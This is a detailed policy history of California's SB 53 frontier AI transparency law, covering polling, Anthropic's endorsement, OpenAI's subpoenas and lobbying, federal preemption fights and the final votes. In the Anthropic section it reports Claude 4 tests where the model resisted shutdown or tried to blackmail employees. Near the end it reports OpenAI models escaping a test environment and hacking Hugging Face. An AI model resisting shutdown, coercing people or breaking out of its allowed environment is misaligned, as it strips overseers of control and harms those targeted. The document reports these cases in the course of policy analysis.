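The sponsors also recruited well-known scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI, endorsed the July amendments. After the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office published statements urging Newsom to sign it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that AI companies faced "fewer legal requirements" than sandwich shops. Support from start-up founders was useful because opponents claimed to be protecting them. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the research software company Elicit, said the bill would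 provide evidence for better policy.

### Opinion polls

The closest polls to the campaign asked about SB 1047 or about AI policy in general, and none of them tested SB 53 itself.

Carnegie California (2025) commissioned the most relevant poll from YouGov, which surveyed 1,601 adults in the state between 27 June and 24 July 2025, in English and Spanish. Respondents wanted the government to require safety tests for the most advanced AI systems and to make the companies explain in detail how they would prevent harm. Such an explanation resembles SB 53's framework, but compulsory testing goes further than the law, which lets each company decide how it tests. Support for a national effort on AI safety differed only slightly between the parties. Carnegie California belongs to the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had helped to lead the governor's working group.

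Two polls from 2024 found strong support for SB 1047. YouGov (2024) surveyed 1,136 registered voters nationwide and found that 80 percent wanted Newsom to sign the bill, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. One of the bill's sponsors paid for that poll, according to Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The *California Likely Voter Survey* found that 77 percent of likely voters supported the proposal after seeing a description of it, including 55 percent who supported it strongly.

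Polls like these show how people react to an idea when a pollster describes it, which may differ from how they react after hearing both sides. They are also weak evidence of whether anyone would vote based on the issue. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 eleven days after its sponsor announced the 80 percent result.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments and in the last week of the session. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Wiener could now cite a frontier developer's support in response to the claim that such companies could not accept the bill.

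Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would have preferred federal rules to a "patchwork" of state ones, but that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. It preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 because the new bill relied on disclosure rather than detailed technical requirements. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because precise tests written into law might soon become outdated.

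Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and it wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft did much the same. Its main argument for the bill was that as models became more powerful, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with rivals. It argued that requiring disclosure would let them compete without making those cuts.

Amodei's example shows this pressure. When Anthropic tested Claude 4, it found that the model sometimes resisted being shut down or tried to blackmail employees, and the results made headlines. A rival that found the same behaviour and kept quiet would have avoided the bad publicity. If enough rivals had done that, Anthropic would have had a reason to stop publishing such results.

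SB 53 removes only part of this pressure. A large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework, but it can still weaken the framework if it discloses the change.

Anthropic also wanted the law to do more. It warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, asked for more detail about companies' tests and safeguards, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. The amendments of 5 September had just done the opposite on the last two points. Anthropic left these requests out of the letter that the privacy committee printed, writing only that no major bill is perfect.

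#### Did Anthropic gain from the rules it backed?

When a company supports regulation of its own industry, people may suspect it of trying to hold back competitors. Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 required, so it would have to change little, while a rival that disclosed less would have to start disclosing more. In July, Anthropic had also published its own proposal for transparency rules, from which the privacy committee took the bill's first revenue threshold.

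Amodei had evidently thought about the charge that Anthropic wanted to keep out start-ups. He told KQED that he liked the bill's distinction between large and small companies because "we don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition." The distinction is a good answer to the charge, since start-ups have few duties under the law.

It is a weaker answer to the charge that Anthropic gained an advantage over other large developers. Requiring the same disclosures from all of them does help a company that was already making them, but this is an intended effect of the law, which removes the reward for disclosing less. The advantage was probably small, since most of Anthropic's main competitors already published similar documents, and Anthropic accepted the same penalties for breaking its promises.

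### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's dealings with the bill's supporters were much more hostile. In early August it served subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, on Encode and on Calvin personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). OpenAI issued them in its court case with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure from a non-profit into a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief in the case as an outside party, supporting some of Musk's arguments.

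Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling the full story on 10 October because, he told Goldman, he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. He wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner, with a demand that included his private messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He believed OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the Legislature was still debating the bill. Encode refused to hand over documents.

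Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had involved itself in the case by siding with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was funding or directing Encode. He called subpoenas routine in litigation. He also said that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that this deputy had called ahead to arrange a time.

Kwon published the subpoena's nine requests, and the blogger thezvi reproduces them in full in *OpenAI #15*, a post very critical of OpenAI. Several concern Musk, as Kwon said. But the fifth covers all of Encode's funding sources, with names, amounts and dates, and the seventh covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", of which any involvement by Musk is only one example.

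Kwon replied that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower list. That may explain why the request was so broad, but not why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state transparency bill at all, unless it had reason to think Musk was behind the bill. Kwon offered no evidence that he was. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's work on both the lawsuit and SB 53, which makes it harder to argue that the bill was incidental to the request.

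Still, SB 53 may not have been the main reason for the subpoenas. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received them. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring, pointed out that all the recipients he knew of had campaigned against the restructuring, and that several had filed nothing in the Musk case. One recipient, the Midas Project, had also signed the August letter for SB 53, but its subpoena did not mention the bill. OpenAI's main target was probably opposition to the restructuring, with Encode's work on SB 53 as an additional one.

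In August, the judge in the case was reconsidering the decision to let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company, "having seen the scope of the discovery", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. That comment was about OpenAI's requests in general and did not single out Encode. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

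There is no sign that the subpoenas changed the bill, but they took up a very small organisation's time during the weeks when legislators were deciding what to cut. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life.

The two sides also disagreed about whether OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Kwon said it had not, and had only suggested ways to fit the bill with other standards. He was formally right, since OpenAI never registered a position with the privacy committee. Calvin said OpenAI had tried to gut the bill, and cited its August letter to Newsom. Transformer reported that Chris Lehane used the letter to ask the governor to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

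Calvin's description of what the request would have done is more accurate. Wiener's office pointed out in September that European rules require companies to disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires them to publish a less detailed version. If signing the European code had been enough, a company could have met California's requirements without publishing a framework.

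## How did the prospect of federal preemption affect the bill?

OpenAI's August letter was part of a larger argument over whether states should regulate AI at all. During 2025, members of Congress and the White House tried to limit state AI laws, mainly through federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. None of their preemption proposals had passed when Newsom signed SB 53. The threat of preemption had little visible effect on the bill's main duties, but legislators added a few clauses on how the law would fit with federal rules.

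### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. One section would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and systems. Two days earlier, more than 30 California legislators from both parties had written to House leaders that the section would endanger public safety and undermine state sovereignty, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

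SB 53 then contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. The moratorium would probably not have covered CalCompute, which placed no duties on AI companies. The whistleblower chapter was harder to classify because it dealt with employment but applied only to AI developers. The moratorium would almost certainly have covered the publication and reporting duties that Wiener added in July. California could still have passed them, but the Attorney General could not have enforced them until the moratorium ended.

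The Senate took up the budget bill under reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is reserved for provisions about federal money. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to keep the moratorium and tied it to federal funding. According to The Markup (2025), its final version would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and broadband. By that account, California could have kept its AI laws by giving up its share of the fund, which was small compared with the state's annual budget of more than $300 billion.

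Despite the concessions, the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Tene wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that the consumer group Public Citizen had counted at least 200 existing laws that the moratorium would have blocked, and that state lawmakers expected Congress to try again.

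### Did the Senate vote clear the way for the July rewrite?

Wiener amended SB 53 on 8 July, a week after the Senate vote, and announced the changes the next day. The timing suggests that he may have been waiting to see whether Congress would make the new duties unenforceable.

The sponsors encouraged this reading. In the sponsors' press release of 9 July, Encode AI called it significant that the announcement came after the moratorium's "demise". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said that California should act now, with the federal government inactive and the moratorium just defeated. But both were explaining why the moment was right for the bill, and neither said that Wiener had held the amendments back until the vote.

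Wiener gave a different explanation. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, recorded after the signing, he said he had started with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047 and planned to consider additions once the working group reported (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said the report "had some really solid recommendations", so he included them. He did not mention the Senate vote. His office's September press release also traced the bill to the report and left out the moratorium. He had described the same plan to KQED in January, months before the House passed the moratorium, so he did not invent it afterwards.

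Wiener also had good reason to add the new duties in early July whatever happened in Washington, because the final report had come out on 17 June and the Assembly's privacy committee was due to hear the bill on 16 July.

The threat of preemption had not stopped the bill earlier, either. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37–0 six days after the U.S. House passed the moratorium. But that version was much less ambitious than the later one, so the vote does not show that Wiener would have pressed ahead with the later version under the same threat.

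Wiener may have privately doubted that it was worth pushing for duties that Congress seemed about to suspend. He had the final report for two weeks before the Senate vote and did not amend the bill in that time. He may have been waiting for the Senate, but drafting a complicated text could equally have taken two weeks. The public evidence suggests that the report caused the rewrite and that the vote removed an obstacle to enforcing it. If the Senate had kept a strict moratorium, Wiener might still have gone ahead, but the result would have been largely symbolic while the moratorium lasted.

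### What OpenAI asked for

On 23 July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for federal agencies. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. It also accepted that states could pass "prudent" laws that did not unduly restrict innovation, without explaining how to identify them. The plan did not override any state law, but it gave California a financial reason to avoid looking hostile to AI companies.

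OpenAI wrote to Newsom less than three weeks later, on 11 August. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, never named SB 53, but it was the main frontier AI bill before the Legislature and the request would have changed it a great deal. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it did either of two things:

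- sign a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show they are complying with the binding EU AI Act;
- enter into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for abilities that matter to national security.

OpenAI would have qualified by both routes without doing anything new, because it had already committed to working with CAISI and had announced the week before that it would sign the code.

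Lehane's best argument was that a federal agency is better placed than a state to run tests that require classified information or national security specialists. This is true, but SB 53 required companies to publish how they tested their own models, and did not require California to test anything. A company can publish this and also let CAISI examine its models. The public would not learn from an agreement with CAISI how a developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

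He also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law that requires public agencies to review the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Private opponents can sue over the review, and opponents of new housing have often used the law to delay construction. The comparison is weak because developers don't need California's approval to release a model under SB 53, and only the Attorney General can sue over the bill's publication and reporting duties.

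### The federal equivalence clause

The final text of SB 53 does let developers use federal rules in place of some California ones. The clause relies on OES, which gained its role in the bill on 5 September, so legislators probably added it in that round of amendments. It works as follows:

1. OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It does not have to designate any.
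2. The federal document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not need to require reports to California.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to OES.
4. From then on, California treats the developer as complying to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
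5. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
6. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

The phrase "substantially equivalent" leaves OES some discretion. OES could probably accept a federal rule that differs slightly from California's, but not one that lets companies wait six months to report an incident.

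Suppose a federal agency publishes guidance asking developers to report the same kinds of incident within ten days, and OES designates that guidance. A company with $3 billion in revenue declares that it will follow the guidance. On 1 March it discovers that it has lost control of a model and that someone has been injured. It must report to the federal agency by 11 March and does not have to report to OES. If it reports on 14 March, it violates California law, even though the state's ordinary 15-day deadline has not passed.

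Companies can usually ignore federal guidance without breaking the law, but under the clause, California can enforce that guidance once a developer has chosen to comply by following it. In the example, the Attorney General could presumably seek a penalty from a large developer that missed the deadline.

The clause could also leave California less informed, because OES may never see a report that a developer files only with a federal agency. The office's annual summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so the state's record would be incomplete unless the federal agency shared the information.

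#### Which duties it covers

The clause covers only the duties in section 22757.13 of the law. For developers, these are the 15-day report to OES and the 24-hour warning in an emergency. A developer that uses a federal standard must still meet the law's requirements on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and whistleblowers.

In their September analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that OES could designate federal laws as complying with "this bill", which could mislead a reader into thinking that a federal rule might replace all of it. Two sentences later, they described the clause more accurately, as possible groundwork for a national standard for "adverse event reporting". MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) also limited the clause to reporting rules.

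#### How much of OpenAI's request it met

SB 53 included OpenAI's general idea that a company might comply with California law by meeting a federal standard, but very little else that OpenAI had asked for.

| OpenAI's request | Signed law |
|---|---|
| Signing the EU code counts as compliance | No. The clause covers only federal documents |
| A safety agreement with a federal agency counts as compliance | No. OES can designate a law, regulation or guidance document, but not a company's agreement |
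| Either one satisfies the state's requirements for frontier developers | A designated document can replace only the incident-reporting duties |
| Exempt smaller developers from burdensome rules | Partly. Frontier developers at or below $500 million in revenue have lighter duties |
| Align state rules with national and international standards | Partly. Large developers must describe how they incorporate such standards, and the state must consider them when it reviews the law's definitions |

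The most important difference is that SB 53 requires a company to meet the federal standard and lets California act if it does not. Signing a document would have been enough under OpenAI's proposal.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's letter led to the clause. Legislators adopted the clause less than four weeks after the letter, and Newsom's administration helped negotiate that round of amendments. But the working group had also discussed reporting systems that involved federal agencies, so the idea could have come from there. Neither Wiener nor the sponsors publicly attributed the clause to OpenAI.

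Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal government entity. If an agreement with CAISI counted as such a contract and required the developer to keep certain test results secret, the developer could argue that it did not have to publish them in California. Its other duties under the bill would remain even if that argument succeeded.

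The law also does not apply where federal law preempts it. This provision adds little, because the US Constitution already makes federal law supreme. The severability clause is more useful because it means the rest of SB 53 can survive if a court strikes down one part. Congress could likewise preempt the incident reporting requirements without affecting CalCompute or the whistleblower chapter.

### The patchwork argument

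Opponents of state regulation argued that a company should not have to follow different AI rules in every state. In its letter, OpenAI (2025) described the choice as one between clear national standards and a "patchwork" that could slow innovation without improving safety, citing a figure of 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures that year.

The number of AI bills greatly exaggerates the problem for frontier developers. MultiState was tracking 1,093 by September. It listed ten that California's Legislature had sent to Newsom alongside SB 53, on subjects such as pricing algorithms, digital replicas of people and police reports written with AI. Some of these could affect an AI company's products, but they would not give it a second set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. Only New York had passed a comparable frontier safety bill by then, although legislators in Michigan and elsewhere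 had introduced others.

Complying with even two state laws can be awkward. A company could meet both New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and California's 15-day deadline by reporting every incident within 72 hours, but its lawyers would still have to check each event against two definitions of an incident. The states also used different tests to decide which developers to cover. This burden is modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. It would grow if 20 states passed conflicting laws, and shrink if other states copied California's, as Illinois legislators largely did in 2026.

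OpenAI added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws, so a patchwork of them would burden only their US competitors. California would indeed struggle to enforce SB 53 against a company with no staff or assets in the United States, but the federal government would have much the same difficulty enforcing a federal law. The argument therefore supports keeping the rules light whoever writes them, and gives little reason to prefer Congress to California.

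Supporters of SB 53 mostly agreed that national rules would be better but pointed out that there weren't any. Anthropic made this point when it endorsed the bill. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Silicon Valley, had said after the moratorium's defeat that states needed flexibility "in the absence of a strong federal standard", according to San José Spotlight's *California lawmakers celebrate AI moratorium stripped from bill*. Newsom later cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework as one reason for California to lead.

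The reply was particularly strong against the moratorium, which would have suspended state rules without putting federal ones in their place. A company that wanted one national safety standard would not have got one. OpenAI's proposal was better in this respect because it pointed to frameworks that already existed. But American law did not require a company to sign the EU code or work with CAISI, so a developer could have stayed outside both. (It would then have had to follow California's rules, which might have encouraged it to sign.)

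States soon had more reason to doubt that Congress would replace their laws with federal ones. In mid-September, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, Cruz said that a moratorium was still alive, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, endorsed Cruz's plan. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a new moratorium bill, H.R. 5388, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he would introduce his own legislation. MultiState reported all of these developments.

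Wiener had little hope of federal safety rules. He told Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, that large technology companies had managed to stop federal regulation, and he described the efforts to block state laws as Trump "rewarding his funders". This is a partisan account of the president's motives, and some supporters of preemption sincerely believed that fragmented rules would harm American companies. As Wiener expected, Congress had passed no frontier safety standard by the time the bill reached Newsom.

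On balance, the patchwork argument gave California little reason to wait for a national law, though it was a good reason for Congress to write one. SB 53 regulated few companies, covered a narrow set of risks, and let a federal standard replace at least its reporting rules. The argument would have been stronger against a state law that told developers how to build their models.

### After the signing

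Trump tried a different approach on 11 December 2025, about ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. In an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force's possible grounds included the interstate commerce argument that Andreessen Horowitz's staff had made in September.

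Trump also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He directed federal communications regulators to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. To displace SB 53, the federal government would need an act of Congress, a valid regulation made under one, or a court ruling. A regulation from the Federal Communications Commission would probably face a lawsuit over whether Congress had given the agency power to regulate AI models.

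The order nevertheless raised a First Amendment objection that might apply to SB 53 and other disclosure laws. It required the Commerce Department's list to include laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. SB 53 is less exposed to this objection than its July version was, because most of what developers must now publish is factual, such as a model's release date or test results. A developer could still object to having to describe how it approaches catastrophic risk, since companies disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

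SB 53 was still in force in August 2026, more than eight months after the order. Federal legislation had not advanced beyond new proposals, including the draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The order's threat of litigation remained, but if a court struck down only one of the law's duties, the severability clause was meant to keep the others in force.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), OpenAI was by then asking California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. It made the request a month after disclosing that its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

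Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that could not afford to comply, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. In August 2025, OpenAI had cited the same concern about small companies to argue that California should require less. In both years, OpenAI could have been sincere about safety and also wanted rules that suited it. But after asking California to defer to federal and European frameworks, it was now asking the state to go beyond its own law. That makes it harder to argue that California should do nothing in order to avoid a patchwork of rules.

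## How did the final hearing and votes go?

SB 53 passed its last committee on 11 September 2025, the Assembly on 12 September and the Senate on 13 September. The votes came so close together because the Assembly had rewritten the bill on the floor on 5 September, a week before the session's scheduled end.

### Why the bill went back to committee

Because of the floor amendments, SB 53 went back to the privacy committee on 8 September under Assembly Rule 77.2. Without such a rule, an author could win a committee's approval for one text and then ask the full house to pass another that no committee had examined. Speaker Robert Rivas sent two other bills back under the same rule as late as 12 September, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025).

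The Assembly needed exceptions to its normal timetable to amend, hear and pass SB 53 within a week, and LegiScan's history of the bill lists three suspended rules.

| Date | Rule suspended | What this made possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Assembly Rule 69(b)(1) | Apparently the floor amendments, which the Assembly adopted the same day |
| 9 September | Joint Rule 62(a) | A committee hearing without the usual public notice |
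| 12 September | Assembly Rule 63 | A final vote on the same day as the bill's second reading |

In the session transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Floor* (2025), Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry called Joint Rule 62(a) "the file notice requirement". The file is the Assembly's published agenda. Suspending Rule 63 let members vote on SB 53 "without reference to file", meaning without waiting for it to come up on a later agenda.

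The committee could approve or block the bill, but had no realistic chance to amend it. California's constitution requires a bill to be public in its final form for 72 hours before a house votes to pass it. An amendment on the afternoon of 11 September would have delayed the vote until 14 September, after the session had ended.

### The hearing

Wiener began by listing the recent changes, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. His list was accurate but selective. He told members that the bill set a penalty of $1 million per violation, without adding that the version they had approved in July allowed up to $10 million. He also said the whistleblower protections would apply to smaller models, but didn't mention that the amendments had removed contractors and many employees from them.

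Nobody at the hearing mentioned the deleted audit requirement, although the same committee had added it in July. The opponents had got what they wanted and the supporters needed votes for the bill as it stood, so both had reason to keep quiet. Members who regretted the deletion could not have reversed it in time.

Neither house held a floor vote on a version of the bill with the audits, which were added after the Senate's vote in May and removed before the bill reached the Assembly floor.

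#### The witnesses

Adam Billen of Encode compared AI to social media, which he said had developed without regulation. He also cited a recent letter in which Attorney General Rob Bonta told a large AI developer that the industry was not doing enough to ensure safety.

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke only about CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. The bill ordered a plan for the cluster, not its construction. She said that Stanford had about 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She offered Empire AI, a public computing project in New York, as a model for California, and said it already had more than 200 researchers working on subjects such as climate models and cancer diagnosis. She also pointed out that the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, had made a public computing cluster the top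 recommendation of its AI report the previous autumn.

The opponents said very little. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for his work, said that her group still opposed the bill unless he amended it, and referred members to its letter. Representatives of TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress each agreed with her in a sentence or two.

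#### The members' questions

Only two members asked questions, both Republicans. Diane Dixon, the vice chair, asked how legislators could be sure they would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the public reaction could do far more damage to innovation than his bill. This argument works only if the bill makes a disaster less likely, which it might do indirectly, through disclosure.

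Dixon then asked for the worst case. Wiener described models that help create nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. He added that models had encouraged children to kill themselves, and conceded that this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". A single suicide would not, because it falls far below the bill's casualty threshold.

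She also doubted that people with bad intentions would obey the law, and suggested that some might run companies below the $500 million revenue threshold. Wiener accepted that someone could always "go rogue". He said the bill struck a balance by giving start-ups simpler duties than companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, gave a better answer. She agreed that such people would not identify themselves, but said the whistleblower protections would let well-meaning employees warn the state about them. This could work at a company of any size, since the protections do not depend on revenue. She also said the protections had been in the bill from the beginning, but did not mention that legislators had just narrowed them.

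Joe Patterson asked how California could apply its law to companies based elsewhere. Wiener answered that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state. He said that he would prefer a single federal rule but did not expect one soon, noting that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law.

The committee approved the bill 12–1, with two members not voting. The member who voted no is not named in the transcript. The committee's July vote had been 10–0, with five members not voting.

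### The Assembly vote

Bauer-Kahan presented SB 53 to the full Assembly late on 12 September. The bill needed 41 votes to pass, and the official journal records 59 in favour and 7 against, with 14 of the 80 members not voting.

| Party | For | Against | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (60) | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Republicans (20) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The four Republicans in favour were Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Kate Sanchez and Natasha Johnson, who had taken her oath of office four days earlier. Carl DeMaio, Stan Ellis, Heather Hadwick, Josh Hoover, Alexandra Macedo, David Tangipa and Greg Wallis voted against.

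Dixon voted for the bill despite her sceptical questions the day before. Macedo voted no, although she had said in July that she looked forward to supporting it on the floor. Added requirements do not easily explain her change of mind. The bill already contained the publication duties when she made that remark and was about to gain the audits, so the September version required less of developers in most respects.

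#### Why some sources give 45–7

Some accounts give the Assembly vote as 45–7. The law firm Fisher Phillips used this figure three days after the vote in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). It also appears, with a note that the roll call was not yet available, in the Senate's floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces. The Assembly took up SB 53 after 10:11 p.m. and Senate staff finished the analysis at 10:23 p.m., so they had less than 12 minutes to record the result.

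The lower figure was almost certainly the first count. In the Assembly, the presiding officer announces the result as soon as the clerk closes the roll, but members can add their votes afterwards if this does not change the outcome. In the CalMatters transcript, the totals announced that day were often well below those in the Assembly's journal.

| Bill | Announced on the floor | Official journal |
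|---|---|---|
| SB 855, on the sale of armories | 61–0 | 80–0 |
| SB 57, on the electricity costs of data centres | 46–14 | 57–18 |
| SB 614, on carbon dioxide pipelines | 58–0 | 74–0 |
| AB 144, on health spending | 50–15 | 61–18 |

Late votes on SB 53 raised the total in favour by 14 and left the total against unchanged, so the correct result is 59–7. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also lists all 59 supporters by name.

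### The Senate's concurrence

The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 29 votes to 8, with three senators not voting. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) dates the vote to 13 September, while LegiScan lists it under both 12 and 13 September. Senators most likely voted after midnight, in a sitting that began on the 12th and, according to CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2025), was still going at 2:53 a.m.

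No Senate committee had examined the publication and reporting duties. That night, Senator Tony Strickland asked why another bill had come straight to the floor, and Wiener replied that this was common at the end of a session. He added that the Senate had just voted on a couple of his own bills that might have gone to committee if they had come up earlier in the year. He did not name them, but SB 53 fits the description.

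The Senate's floor analysis summarized the bill correctly, but a senator who read only its arguments for and against would have gotten a poor idea of the final text. It reprinted an old statement from Wiener's office saying that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General, who could also adjust whom the law covered. The 5 September amendments had changed both provisions. The analysis also included an outdated complaint from Chamber of Progress about a compute cost threshold.

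#### Who changed sides?

In May, the Senate had passed SB 53 by 37–0, with all ten Republicans in favour and three Democrats not voting. At least five of the eight senators who voted against the bill in September must therefore have voted for it in May.

The Senate's daily summary and LegiScan's bill history give only vote totals, so they do not show which senators switched. The eight opponents were probably Republicans, because all seven opponents in the Assembly were. If so, eight of the Senate's ten Republicans voted against a bill they had supported in May.

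The senators had good reason to reconsider. Since May, the bill had gained its publication and reporting duties and penalties for breaking them, and business groups had come to oppose it. A senator could consistently support the first version and reject the second. These changes probably explain most of the switches.

### Was the final vote bipartisan?

The Senate's vote in May was bipartisan, but the bill was much smaller then. The final votes were only weakly bipartisan. In the Assembly, one in five Republicans supported SB 53, and more of them voted against it than for it. The 55 Democratic votes were enough to pass it without Republican support.

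The nine Republicans who did not vote are harder to classify. The journal records all nine voting for the bill taken up just before SB 53, so they had not gone home. Some probably chose not to take a position. A bill needs 41 votes to pass however many members vote, so withholding a vote does as much to stop it as voting no, but lets a member avoid going on record against AI safety rules.

SB 53 met less Republican resistance than some other Democratic bills. Earlier that evening, all 20 Assembly Republicans had voted against SB 63, a transportation bill that Wiener had also written. Only seven voted against SB 53.

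The Senate vote provides less evidence of Republican support. All 29 votes in favour could have come from the chamber's 30 Democrats, and if the eight opponents were Republicans, at most two Republicans supported the final bill. It is more accurate to say that SB 53 passed with Democratic votes and a little Republican support in the Assembly.

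## Why did Newsom sign SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047?

Newsom publicly justified signing SB 53 by citing his working group's report and the lack of federal rules. He did not explain in his signing message or press release why he now accepted the compute threshold he had criticised a year earlier.

### From 23 to 29 September

The Legislature presented the bill to Newsom at 2 p.m. on 23 September, according to FastDemocracy. His deadline was almost certainly 13 October, the date the California State Association of Counties (CSAC) gives in *Governor’s Deadline to Act on Lingering Legislation Approaches* (2025). Micheli (2025), in *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions*, also calls that date the last day for bill actions, although MultiState gives a deadline of 12 October and Transformer one of 15 October. Newsom therefore signed SB 53 two weeks before he had to.

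Newsom hinted at his decision on 24 September, the day after the bill reached him. In an interview with Bill Clinton at Clinton's annual conference in New York, he said that a bill on his desk "strikes the right balance" and that "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry". He did not name the bill, and his office declined to clarify, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025), though Russell's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom says he will sign AI regulation* reported the remarks as a promise to sign SB 53. *California governor facing balancing act as AI bills head to his desk* (Miller, 2025) counted more than a dozen AI bills on their way to him. But his description fitted SB 53 well, since his staff had helped negotiate it and Anthropic had endorsed it.

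Supporters were still appealing to Newsom that week. In a letter to him on 24 September, more than 20 technology and youth safety groups argued that children would be safer if social media had started out with "basic guardrails like this" (quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). Senator Scott Wiener's office had already published a set of endorsements. In one, Steve Newman, who co-founded the start-up behind what became Google Docs, called the bill "reasonable and well-informed" and urged Newsom to sign it.

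The Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto SB 53 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). GovTech's *Newsom Vows to Sign AI Bill, Other Tech Bills Await Action* described a "last-ditch lobbying effort" by industry groups with more than $200 million in combined funding, which is not the amount they spent on SB 53.

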